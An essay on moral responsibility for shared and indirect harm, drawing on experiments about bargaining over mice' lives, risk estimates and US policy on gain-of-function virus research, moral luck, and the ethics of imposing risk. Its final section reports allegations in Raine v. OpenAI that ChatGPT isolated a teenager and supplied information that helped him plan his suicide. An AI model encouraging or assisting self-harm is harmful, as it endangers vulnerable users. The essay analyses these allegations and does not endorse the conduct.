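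In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020), Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir tested that objection with 604 participants in Zurich. If participants turned down the money offered to them, the experimenters donated 60 Swiss francs to pay for surgery on a leprosy patient in India. The table gives the share of participants willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
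|---|---|---|
| Deciding without a market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The market made almost no difference when the number of rounds was the same. Falk and Szech in effect compared the top left figure with the bottom right one, which makes the market look corrupting. Part of the increase over ten rounds comes from counting anyone who accepted a low price even once as willing. If each person's median price is used instead, the share is about 57 per cent with or without a market, which is still well above 41 per cent.

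The increase came from people whose answers varied, most of whom turned down a low price in at least one round and accepted one in another. Bartling and colleagues tentatively suggest that doing the right thing once may make people feel entitled to do the wrong thing later. If so, the finding may matter for employees, who rarely decide once and for all whether to take part in something harmful and could give in on any working day.

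In the two-person market, either trader could save the mouse by refusing to trade, so the experiment couldn't show how people behave when one refusal is not enough.

### When one refusal is not enough

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) tested whether people are more willing to cause harm when they share responsibility for it. They put 128 people into groups of eight, each responsible for eight mice. Everyone chose at the same time, without talking, whether to take €10. If even one person in a group took the money, all eight of its mice died. In these groups, 58.6 per cent of people took it, compared with 46.0 per cent of those deciding alone about one mouse. At least one person in every group took the money, so all the groups' mice died.

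The difference is only just statistically significant, and the comparison group is apparently the same 124 people as in the 2013 experiment. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a different harm, giving people a choice between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of the 121 people who decided alone, 39.7 per cent kept the money. Another 120 people decided in groups where one selfish choice destroyed the whole donation of €120. Of these, 58.3 per cent kept the money, and no group donated anything.

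Falk and colleagues explain the effect with a model. Suppose a woman would let eight mice die only for €90 or more. If she decided alone, she would turn down €10. In a group, refusing saves the mice only if the other seven people all refuse too. If she thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance of that, refusing is worth a tenth of €90 to her on average, or €9. That is less than the €10 she would give up, so she takes the money.

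More generally, let *c* be the value in euros that she places on the mice and *p* the chance that all the others refuse. Taking the money is worth 10 − *c* to her, since the mice then certainly die. Refusing is worth −(1 − *p*)*c*, since they die unless everyone else refuses. If only results matter to her, she takes the money whenever the first quantity is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

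*p* × *c* ≤ 10

When she decides alone, *p* is 1, so she takes the money only if the mice are worth €10 or less to her. In the actual groups, about 41 per cent of people refused. If the groups formed at random, the chance that seven particular people would all refuse was about 0.414 to the seventh power, or 1 in 480. Someone who knew this and cared only about results would take €10 even if the mice were worth €4,000 to her.

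The effect also compounds, because some people would take the money even if they were deciding alone, which lowers everyone else's chance of making a difference. People with slightly stronger objections then take it too, which lowers the chance further. Falk and colleagues calculate that in groups of eight this would continue, as people learned what to expect, until practically everyone who reasoned this way took the money. In groups of three, the process could instead stop with only 14 per cent taking it, provided people trusted the others to refuse.

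The evidence broadly fits the model. People who thought their choice was more likely to be decisive were much less likely to take the money. When the researchers unexpectedly repeated the charity experiment, the share of people who chose selfishly rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups, whose members had just learned that someone had destroyed the donation. It hardly changed among people deciding alone. However, the model leaves out other possible motives. Falk and colleagues acknowledge that some group members might have taken the money to avoid ending up poorer than selfish people in their group.

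Contrary to the model's prediction, about 18 per cent of the people who felt certain that their choice could not save the mice refused the money. In another version of the charity experiment, 240 people chose in turn and could see what had happened before. Once someone had destroyed the donation, only eight of the 153 people who came later turned down the €10. Few people in either experiment followed the Solzhenitsyn principle, that a wrong should not come into the world through oneself.

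But the two refusals differ. When people chose in turn, someone who took the money after the donation was already lost arguably harmed nobody. Two people who chose at the same time to let the mice die resemble Parfit's two gunmen, either of whose shots would have been enough to kill. It would be consistent to condemn those two people and excuse the person who took the money later.

### How observers judge indirect harm

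People who face the choice themselves have a reason to be lenient, so the judgments of uninvolved people are useful. In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009), participants read about a drug company, X, that had a barely profitable cancer drug. In some versions, X tripled the price to $9 a pill. In others, it sold the drug to a smaller company, Y, which raised the price by the same amount. Participants rated how unethical X had been, from 1 to 10. In one experiment, 518 people each read a single version, and in another, 43 people read all four.

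| What company X did | Rating by people who read one version | Rating by people who read all four |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the drug to Y, which raised the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold the drug to Y, knowing that Y would raise the price | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Kept the drug and paid Y to sell it at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

People who read only one version judged company X more leniently whenever it acted through Y, even when Y was just a hired distributor. Those who could compare the versions were lenient only if company X might not have foreseen or controlled the price rise. The trials of the Zyklon B suppliers also depended on knowledge and control.

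In three earlier experiments, the company's indirect method did more harm than its direct one. One experiment compared a developer that cleaned up 40 per cent of the toxic waste on its land before building homes with a developer that sold the land to a buyer who cleaned up none. People who read only one story rated the first developer as more unethical, but those who read both thought the second was worse. This shows that comparison draws attention to the amount of harm. It doesn't isolate the effect of the intermediary, because the amount of harm also differed. The four-version experiment does, but it used only one story and 43 people, too few to rule out a small remaining difference.

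Motive seems to be part of the explanation. In another experiment, Paharia and colleagues asked some participants to consider, before judging the sale, whether company X had sold the drug to avoid bad publicity. These participants gave the sale 5.42, compared with 4.40 from those who considered the question afterwards. People apparently don't ask why a company uses an intermediary unless something prompts them to.

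In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), an economic experiment by Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, one player could either choose between an equal and an unequal division of money among four people or hand the decision to a second player. Both of these players gained from the unequal division, and the other two, who lost from it, could pay to punish them. When the second player chose the unequal division, the losers punished that player heavily and largely spared the first. People were also more likely to delegate when punishment was possible, which suggests that avoiding blame was one of their motives.

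Bartling and Fischbacher proposed measuring a person's responsibility by how much his act raised the probability of the unequal outcome. Their measure predicted punishment better than theories based on inequality or reciprocity did. A delegate who makes the final choice scores highly because he removes all uncertainty about the outcome. But the measure can understate the responsibility of a player who delegates already knowing what the delegate will do, because delegating then raises the probability as much as choosing directly would.

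In 2015 Bartling, Fischbacher and Simeon Schudy studied groups that voted in turn on an unequal division, and found that people mainly punished the voter who cast the deciding vote. A recent replication with a broader design did not confirm this. Punishment depended more on who first voted for the unequal division than on who cast the deciding vote. Observers' judgements about shared responsibility therefore seem to depend on details of the experiment.

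Observers sometimes put more blame on the party further from the harm. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) describes an oil spill involving two companies, one that made the decisions about a faulty rig and one that installed it. Participants held the company that made the decisions more responsible. Bartling and Fischbacher found the opposite when people delegated a choice, but their delegates could choose freely, whereas the installer was carrying out another company's decision. Observers seem to consider who made the decision as well as who acted last.

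### A moral distinction or an excuse

These results may come from a sincere belief that a person does less wrong if she acts through someone else or if her refusal would change nothing. Or they may come from a bias that people would reject if they thought about it, but that lets them take the money and feel better about it.

Paharia and colleagues think the leniency towards company X was a bias, mainly because it disappeared when people compared cases in which the company had the same knowledge and control. They suggest that people may imagine blame as a fixed amount, so that blaming one company leaves less blame for the other. Responsibility need not be limited in this way, as the neglected safety devices at Bhopal showed.

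The group experiments fit this explanation less well. Someone who takes €10 because her refusal has a 1 in 480 chance of saving the mice may have the wrong moral theory, but she is not obviously confused. She is applying the replaceability argument that some of the Manhattan Project's scientists could have used. Participants also don't seem to have exaggerated their own powerlessness. In the charity experiment, they greatly overestimated their chance of being decisive, and 87 uninvolved observers made much the same estimate on average. The average could still hide some self-deception. The researchers asked for these estimates after people had chosen, so those who took the money might have lowered their estimates to justify taking it, while others raised theirs.

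Better evidence would come from asking the same people to judge themselves, strangers and those who had harmed them. Someone who sincerely holds the distinction should excuse a stranger as readily as herself, and should accept the excuse even when she is the one harmed. If she accepts it only when it benefits her, it is probably a rationalisation. It would also help to ask people to compare cases side by side and then defend the distinction, although failing to explain a judgement does not prove it wrong.

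The evidence on how people judge themselves is mixed. Traders in the mouse market said they felt less guilty. In a series of experiments covered in Behavioral Scientist's *“Just Following Orders” Doesn’t Let You Off the Hook Psychologically*, the psychologists Maayan Malter, Sonia Kim and Janet Metcalfe asked people to imagine making a difficult decision that led to a tragedy, such as a mayor's choice of Covid policy. These participants, however, expected to feel more culpable if they had followed a superior's order than if they had decided for themselves. Because the tragedies were imagined, the results may not predict how someone would feel after a real one.

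Behaviour alone cannot settle the moral question, because people often do things they think are wrong. Bartling and colleagues asked 62 other people how most people would rate someone who took 20 francs and so prevented the donation for surgery. All but one expected most people to call it inappropriate. Yet 63 of the 102 people who decided alone for a single round were willing to do it for 20 francs or less, so their willingness is poor evidence that they thought it was acceptable. It would be useful to ask the same question about someone in a group of eight. If most people called taking the money acceptable in that case, that would be some evidence that they sincerely believe being replaceable makes a moral difference.

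Even then, we couldn't tell whether a belief is true from how sincere or popular it is, or from whether people hold it for selfish reasons. To help himself sleep, Tom may tell himself that he is only the accountant, and he may still be right that he does nothing wrong by staying. But the experiments give him a reason to distrust his feeling of innocence. He could repeat Paharia and colleagues' comparison by imagining that he makes the manager's decisions himself, with no more knowledge or control than he really has. If his part then seems much worse, he was probably relying on the manager's presence to excuse him.

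## Research on enhanced viruses: a small chance of very many deaths

Scientists who make viruses more dangerous in order to study them expect nobody to die, unlike the people who took the money in the mouse experiments, who all expected a death to follow. So far the scientists have probably been right, but an accident in one of their laboratories could start a pandemic without anyone else doing anything wrong. For example, a virologist who unknowingly catches an altered virus and takes the bus home could be a direct cause of the deaths that follow.

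The dispute over this research began in 2011, after two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin and Tokyo, and an American government grant supported both. H5N1 had killed nearly 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it did not naturally spread through the air between humans. Supporters hoped to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic, while critics feared that the altered virus would start one. People often call such work gain-of-function research, though the term also covers many harmless experiments.

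### What a year in one laboratory might cost

In October 2014 the American government paused new funding for experiments of this kind on flu, SARS and MERS viruses. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, who worked at a centre for health security, supported the pause and tried to estimate the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, built their estimate from four quantities:

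1. The chance that someone catches the virus. High-containment American laboratories had recorded four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year.
2. The chance that the infection then spreads out of control. Simple models gave 5 to 60 per cent.
3. The share of the world's 7 billion people who would catch it. Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent.
4. The share of infected people who would die. They used 1 per cent for a much weakened virus and 60 per cent for the worst case.

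The first two quantities give a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. The other two give the death toll. At the low end, 24 per cent of 7 billion people is 1.68 billion, and 1 per cent of those is about 17 million. Lipsitch and Inglesby print 2 million instead. This looks like a mistake, because only 17 million fits their final result. At the high end they print 1.4 billion, slightly less than their factors imply. Multiplying the chance of a pandemic by the death toll gives 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Estimates based on accident records and hours worked at one American institute were even higher, at 10,000 to over 10 million expected deaths per full-time worker per year.

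An estimate of 2,000 expected deaths is an average, not a prediction that about 2,000 people will die. Even on the higher estimate of the risk, a laboratory would start a pandemic in only one year out of 1,000. The measure is still useful because small risks add up. If ten laboratories did this work for 30 years, the chance of at least one pandemic would be between 3 and 26 per cent, even though each laboratory could truthfully say that its own risk in any one year was tiny.

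Expected deaths also don't distinguish a certain loss of 1,700 lives from a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 17 million. Some people think the gamble is worse, because a pandemic would also overwhelm hospitals and governments. Others would prefer it, because it will almost certainly kill nobody. Nor do expected deaths show who bears the risk or whether those people get anything in return.

### One escape in 33 billion years

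Fouchier objected in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that these figures did not account for the precautions in his laboratory. He started from the same accident records and lowered the estimated risk step by step. The table shows roughly how much each step lowered the estimate and how Lipsitch and Inglesby responded in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

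| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus, and only ten people use the laboratory | 14 | The true rate for viruses could still be almost as high as 0.2 per cent |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Staff are vaccinated | 3 | The accident records already reflect vaccination against many of the agents |
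| Staff take antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | The records already reflect prompt treatment too |
| Vaccinated and treated people give off less virus | 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more realistic |
| Exposed staff go into quarantine | 100 | No data support the number |
| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well among people | 2 | Fouchier had earlier called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" |

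Together these steps divide the risk by about 40 million. Fouchier concluded that, less than once in 33 billion years, his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to others. Michael Selgelid's ethical analysis, *Gain-of-Function Research*, quotes a remark that this period is more than twice the age of the universe. Even if such an escape killed 1.4 billion people, the expected toll would be only about 0.04 deaths per laboratory per year.

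Most of the gap depends on one assumption, that somebody notices the exposure before the virus spreads. Otherwise, nobody takes the drugs or goes into quarantine, and the infected worker probably gives off far more virus. Suppose staff miss one dangerous exposure in ten, and these three safeguards then do nothing. With all of Fouchier's other numbers unchanged, an escape becomes about 5,000 times as likely, or roughly once in seven million years. That is still very rare, but his other safeguards also assume that the accident happens inside his laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that in three recent incidents at the CDC, the American public health agency, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly believed it was safe.

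Multiplying the factors together also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Those at Bhopal did not, partly because the same managers had cut the same budgets. When a calculation gives a risk as small as one in 33 billion, the chance of a mistake in the calculation matters more than the result, as *Probing the Improbable* (Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, 2010) argues about extreme risks. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier is wrong and his critics are right, the expected deaths are between 2 and 1,400 per laboratory-year.

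The critics' estimate also has weaknesses, several of which they listed themselves. The real fatality rate could be below 1 per cent, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific later produced a somewhat lower estimate for the American government. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, it put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent for all such research in the United States, rather than for one laboratory. Gryphon also judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, two of its staff, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), called for more basic research into how laboratory accidents happen.

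Fouchier also argued that natural flu pandemics come about every 30 years, far more often than any plausible accident. This alone doesn't justify the research, because the risk of an accident adds to the natural risk. But if the research cut the natural risk by 1 per cent, it would prevent one pandemic about every 3,000 years, which might outweigh much of the danger his critics feared. Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted that it had any such effect, and wanted to compare its benefits with those of other flu research the same money could fund. They also noticed that if viruses adapted to ferrets often spread poorly among people, as in Fouchier's last step, the experiments are safer but also worse at showing which natural viruses to fear.

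### American policy since the pause

New guidance replaced the funding pause in 2017, and a stricter 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), in which he blamed the previous administration for weak oversight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order required officials to end federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research and to replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued notices on carrying out the order that May and June, both listed in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

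The replacement came more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a more harmful or more transmissible agent. An independent board must review proposals for research that might produce such an outcome, to make sure the ban does not cover them. The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the board, 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions and 180 days to finish their own rules. The 2025 order's suspension of funding continues until the rules and the board are in place.

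The policy instructs officials to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm when they decide whether research meets its definition of banned work. This instruction is in a footnote to the definition, while the policy's statement that such research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance" sounds like an absolute moral constraint. The ban does not cover privately funded research, and it exempts purely computational work unless a country or organisation on the government's list of concerns is involved.

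In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson supports the policy, which he believes forbids experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and welcomes its case-by-case review of uncertain proposals. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the banned categories are so broad that the country will be less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In August 2026, NIH proposed extending its laboratory safety rules from genetically engineered material to all biohazards (*Request for Comment*).

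### If nothing escapes

Suppose two technicians, Ada and Ruth, skip the same safety check one evening because they are tired. Nothing happens in Ada's laboratory, but a virus escapes from Ruth's and kills 10,000 people. Most people would blame Ruth far more, although both women made the same choice for the same reason.

Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams named this problem moral luck in papers from 1976. Nagel described a driver who has neglected his brakes and kills a child only if one happens to run into the road. We believe people should answer only for what they control, but we also believe the driver who kills has more to answer for than the one who gets home safely. Nagel saw no comfortable way to give up either belief. Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. This driver will feel a regret that no bystander feels, which Williams called agent-regret,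 and we would think less of him if he got over it too easily.

Michael Zimmerman has suggested that Ruth is responsible for more things than Ada, including 10,000 deaths, but is no more to blame. Chockler and Halpern's two measures, which helped to analyse the Bhopal accident, lead to a similar conclusion. Ruth's degree of responsibility for the deaths is 1, while Ada is responsible for none, but their degrees of blame are equal because they had the same beliefs when they acted. This view seems the most plausible. Ruth may feel something that Ada has no reason to feel, but Ada still has no excuse. Similarly, the managers at Bhopal were as reckless the day before the leak as they were on the day itself.

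Luck still plays some part on this view, because it affects who faces the test. If Ada had become a librarian, she might have been just as careless without endangering anyone.

Criminal guilt often depends on results. The managers at Bhopal could not have been guilty of causing death by negligence if nobody had died. American policy on virus research mostly applies regardless of results. If a project turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the lead scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The U.S. Government can withdraw funding over a failure to recognise and report such research, and can bar the scientist and the institution from federal life sciences money for up to five years, even if nothing has escaped. So the rule penalises some culpable ignorance as well as deliberate concealment.

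### Whether a risk wrongs people it never harms

Ada was careless, but a researcher who follows every rule may still put people at risk. If she is lucky, they will never know they were in danger. Philosophers disagree about whether she could have wronged any of them.

Suppose a man points a six-chamber revolver with one bullet at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the stranger never finds out. Almost everyone would think the man did something terrible, and many would say he wronged the stranger. But if a one in six chance of death violates someone's rights, it is hard to say why a one in a billion chance does not. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small the chance must be before imposing it stops being a violation. If any chance were enough, nearly everything would be forbidden, but any other threshold seems arbitrary. He considered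 letting people take risks as long as they compensated anyone they harmed, but he objected that people who know they are in danger may suffer from fear even if nothing happens to them, and nobody would compensate them for it.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *The Realm of Rights* (1990), doubted that people have a right against risk in addition to their right not to be harmed. On her approach, a researcher whose risky work harms no one may have acted wrongly without violating anyone's rights. John Oberdiek disagrees, and in *Imposing Risk* (2017) he compares imposing a risk to laying hidden traps across someone's path. Even if she never steps on one, she has lost a safe route and, with it, some control over her life.

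A critic can reply that someone who was never going to step on a trap had a safe route all along. This reply is stronger when the chance of harm is one in a billion than in the case of the bedroom gunman. But people can avoid a road they think is dangerous, while nobody can be sure of avoiding a pandemic. So if Oberdiek is right about traps, a substantial risk of a pandemic is especially serious because it leaves people without any safe route.

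If Thomson is right, people far from Rotterdam could criticise Fouchier's experiments, but could not claim that he owed them anything unless the virus reached them. If Oberdiek is right, Fouchier owed them a justification in advance. Both views allow some risks, so both need an account of which risks are acceptable.

### A one-in-a-million risk to a million people

The simplest condition for imposing a risk on others is their consent. Laboratory staff can consent to the risk of infection, but nobody can ask 7 billion people, and if each had a veto, one refusal would stop any experiment. A second possible condition is that the laboratory compensates the people it harms. Compensation works for damaged property but less well for deaths, and no laboratory could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

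In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but accepts that applying this right strictly would make social life impossible. He therefore allows a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. For example, I may endanger you by driving to work because you may endanger me in the same way, and we both gain from the arrangement. Someone who has no car and lives beside a motorway could reasonably object that this arrangement is unfair to her.

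Contractualists hold that a principle must be justifiable to each person separately, so small objections from many people do not add up to a large one. They disagree about whether to judge a risk by each person's prospects before it is taken or by the complaint of whoever is eventually harmed. For example, suppose a project would save each of a million people an hour of travel but expose each to a one in a million chance of death. The table shows three ways the danger could be spread.

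| How the deaths would occur | Chance that nobody dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk is independent of the others' | 37% | 1 |
| One person, chosen at random, is certain to die | 0% | 1 |
| Either everyone dies or nobody does | 99.9999% | 1 |

In the first row, the chance that nobody dies is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37 per cent. Expected deaths and each person's risk are the same in every row. People routinely accept a risk this large when they drive a few hundred miles. If only their prospects beforehand matter, the project might be justifiable to each of them in all three cases.

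Johann Frick defends this approach in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He imagines a disease that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of complete recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. Frick thinks it is permissible to choose the second, because it gives each child better prospects, although about 1,000 will die. To stop the theory from allowing too much, he also requires each step of a plan to be justifiable to everyone at the time it is taken. This rules out a lottery that picks people for lethal medical experiments, which might improve everyone's prospects, because someone would later have to force a known person into the laboratory.

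Critics such as Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve reply that we already know some children will die, even if we do not yet know which ones. They argue that if we did know, we could not justify the second vaccine to those children by saying that it protects the other children's legs. The objection is powerful, but it could forbid a great deal. In the first row of the table, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one person will die so that others can save an hour, and many ordinary conveniences involve the same trade-off on a larger scale.

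Neither version handles the third row well, though it most resembles a pandemic. If only prospects matter, the third row is no worse than the others. If the eventual victims' complaints matter, it may even look better, because there will almost certainly be no victims, and a million complaints count for no more than one. But many people would think it worse for a whole city to face destruction together. To explain why, a contractualist probably has to give weight to the number of victims, or appeal to a loss that no single person bears, such as the end of a community.

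Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures put the average person's risk of death from one year of research in one laboratory at between 1 in 3.5 million and 1 in 5,000. The lower figure is smaller than many risks that people accept for a minor benefit, while the higher one exceeds an American's yearly chance of dying on the roads. Fouchier's figures put the risk below 1 in 100 billion, which hardly anyone could reasonably object to.

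### Roads, vaccines and viruses

Some ordinary industries are almost certain to kill people. More than 100 workers die at American road construction sites in a typical year, so a government that approves a large road-building programme can predict that some workers will die. The old smallpox vaccine killed about one in every million people who received it for the first time. Few people consider road engineers or the vaccine's makers murderers, although their work was far more likely to cause a death than a year of Fouchier's research.

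Several things make these deaths easier to justify. The people at risk usually share in the benefit, as vaccinated people did when smallpox was common. Road workers know their job is dangerous and are paid for it, though someone with no other way to earn a living has not consented very freely. Their families can often claim compensation, and the United States has a fund for people injured by vaccines. The deaths are frequent enough to count, so officials can see whether a precaution works. The activity can also stop when the benefit no longer justifies the danger. American doctors ended routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, after the disease became so rare that the vaccine was the greater threat to most of their patients.

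Research on enhanced viruses meets these conditions less well. Its benefits could reach everyone, but they are uncertain, and rich countries would probably get any new vaccine first. The public has consented only in the weak sense that elected governments have approved and paid for the work, and people abroad have not consented even in that sense. Nobody can learn the rate of laboratory pandemics by counting them, as officials count deaths on building sites. This is also why two groups of experts could start from the same records and reach very different answers.

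There may also be safer ways to get the same knowledge. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) applies the Nuremberg Code, a statement of research ethics written after the trials of Nazi doctors. Lipsitch and Galvani take the Code to mean that an experiment that endangers human life must promise enough benefit to offset the risk, and that there must be no safer way to get that benefit. One could object that the Code protects people who take part in experiments, and the public is not taking part. But it would be strange if a researcher needed a stronger justification for endangering ten volunteers than for endangering everyone else. *The Ethics of Biosafety Considerations in Gain-of-Function Research* (Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson, 2015) develops an ethical framework for assessing dangers to the public.

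If Fouchier's estimate is right, these concerns don't matter much. American construction kills about one worker in 10,000 each year, so the expected deaths at a building company with 400 employees are about equal to the upper figure for Fouchier's laboratory, and nobody expects builders to get the world's consent. If Lipsitch and Inglesby are closer to the truth, the research fails nearly every condition, and only a very large benefit that nothing safer could provide would justify it.

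A researcher who has to decide before the dispute is settled should not simply adopt the estimate that lets her continue. Fouchier disclosed that he worked in the field and held a related patent, and Lipsitch had already argued publicly against the experiments. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that people without a personal stake should assess the risk. Given the gap between the estimates, waiting for such an assessment would take some time, but going ahead without one may impose thousands of expected deaths. A technician on an approved project can reasonably rely on the reviewers to have checked the danger. The scientist who designed the experiment has less right to rely on them, because they depend largely on what she tells them.

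## Deaths linked to chatbots, and harm done by AI agents

A virologist may not know whether a virus will escape, but she knows roughly what it would do if it did. AI developers are often unsure even what their systems would do, because the systems learn from data and can respond to new situations in ways nobody chose. Several families have sued, claiming that developers are responsible for deaths that followed long conversations with a chatbot.

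### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, for schoolwork in September 2024 and gradually began confiding in it about his mental health. His parents filed the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) in August 2025 and later expanded it. OpenAI disputes the allegations in both versions.

The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* alleges that the chain of events began with OpenAI's decisions about its product. To keep people talking, OpenAI gave GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, a memory for personal details, a humanlike manner and a tendency to agree with users. Guidelines from 2022 had required the model to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI instructed it to let distressed users feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation".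 In February 2025, OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to take extra care instead.

The family alleges that the chatbot then drew Adam away from the people close to him and gave him information that helped him plan his death. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

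They also blame rushed testing. Sam Altman, the chief executive, allegedly brought the launch forward to beat a Google event by one day and overruled safety staff who wanted more time, which cut months of testing to a week. The plaintiffs infer from a later OpenAI document that the company had mostly tested GPT-4o with single questions. The model scored 100 per cent on those tests for handling requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5 per cent in conversations with several turns, which is how people use it.

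The complaint quotes the rules directly but infers why OpenAI changed them. It also seems to overstate the first change. The 2022 text it quotes required the model to refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which is not obviously a ban on all discussion of suicide. The later rules required the model to suggest seeking support and never to encourage self-harm. Whoever wrote them may have believed that a flat refusal leaves people alone when they most need help. That could still have been a negligent mistake, but it would be very different from knowingly accepting deaths for the sake of growth. OpenAI's handling of the 377 flagged messages is harder to excuse, because it had already built software that could recognise the danger.

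OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company blamed Adam's "misuse" and pointed out that its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm. It added that he had told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in just the way OpenAI had programmed it to work.

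The Raines' case has moved slowly. In February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge combined it with 11 other suits and paused them all until a new judge took over (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported combining the cases, and the Raines opposed it. Five of the eight suits in the original request to combine cases claimed wrongful death (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In August, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

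In October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. That month, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's design, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026).

### Whether the chatbot made a difference

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make the but-for test harder to apply, though they do not show that he would have died that April without ChatGPT, since many people have such thoughts and never act on them. The number of people who use ChatGPT adds to the difficulty. The complaint quotes Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and "still died". Many of them might have died whatever the chatbot did.

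For example, suppose that 1,500 users would die by suicide each week in any case, and that a careless design raises the number by 150, to 1,650. The chance that the design made the difference in any particular death is only 150 in 1,650, or about 9 per cent. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so a court with no other evidence would have to reject every family's claim. That defence would not excuse staff morally if they knew of the increase, because they would know that they were contributing to about 150 deaths a week, even if they could never name one of the victims. The Raines have better evidence than statistics, since Adam's chat logs record what the model told him.

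The complaint says that Altman presents the problem as one of saving suicidal users, while the family says that ChatGPT played an active part in Adam's death. These accounts differ over whether OpenAI allowed harm or did it. Leaving flagged messages unanswered looks like allowing harm, at least if OpenAI had no special duty to step in. Supplying information and encouragement that someone then acts on looks more like doing harm, because the replies are part of what leads to the death. If the family is right about the logs, OpenAI did both, and supplying the information and encouragement would be far harder to justify.

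### Whose choice comes in between

Even if the replies contributed to Adam's death, nobody at OpenAI wrote them. Several steps separate an engineer from a user, and someone else might make a free choice at each one. The table lists these steps.

| Step | What happens next | Does someone else's free choice intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| From engineer to manager | A manager decides that the engineer's work is ready | Yes, though the engineer built it for release |
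| From manager to company | Senior executives approve the launch | Yes, unless the manager has the final say |
| From company to model | The model produces replies | No: the model is not a responsible agent in law |
| From model to user | The user acts on the replies | It depends on the user's state of mind and on what the model told him |

The first two choices do little to separate an engineer from the harm. As the Bhopal case showed, a later person's free act breaks the causal chain only if that person meant to cause the harm, and no manager at OpenAI wanted a user to die. So the engineer's responsibility depends mostly on what he knew and what he could influence. An engineer who built the memory feature has a good excuse if he reasonably believed that colleagues had tested its effect on vulnerable users, but not if he knew they hadn't and could have said so.

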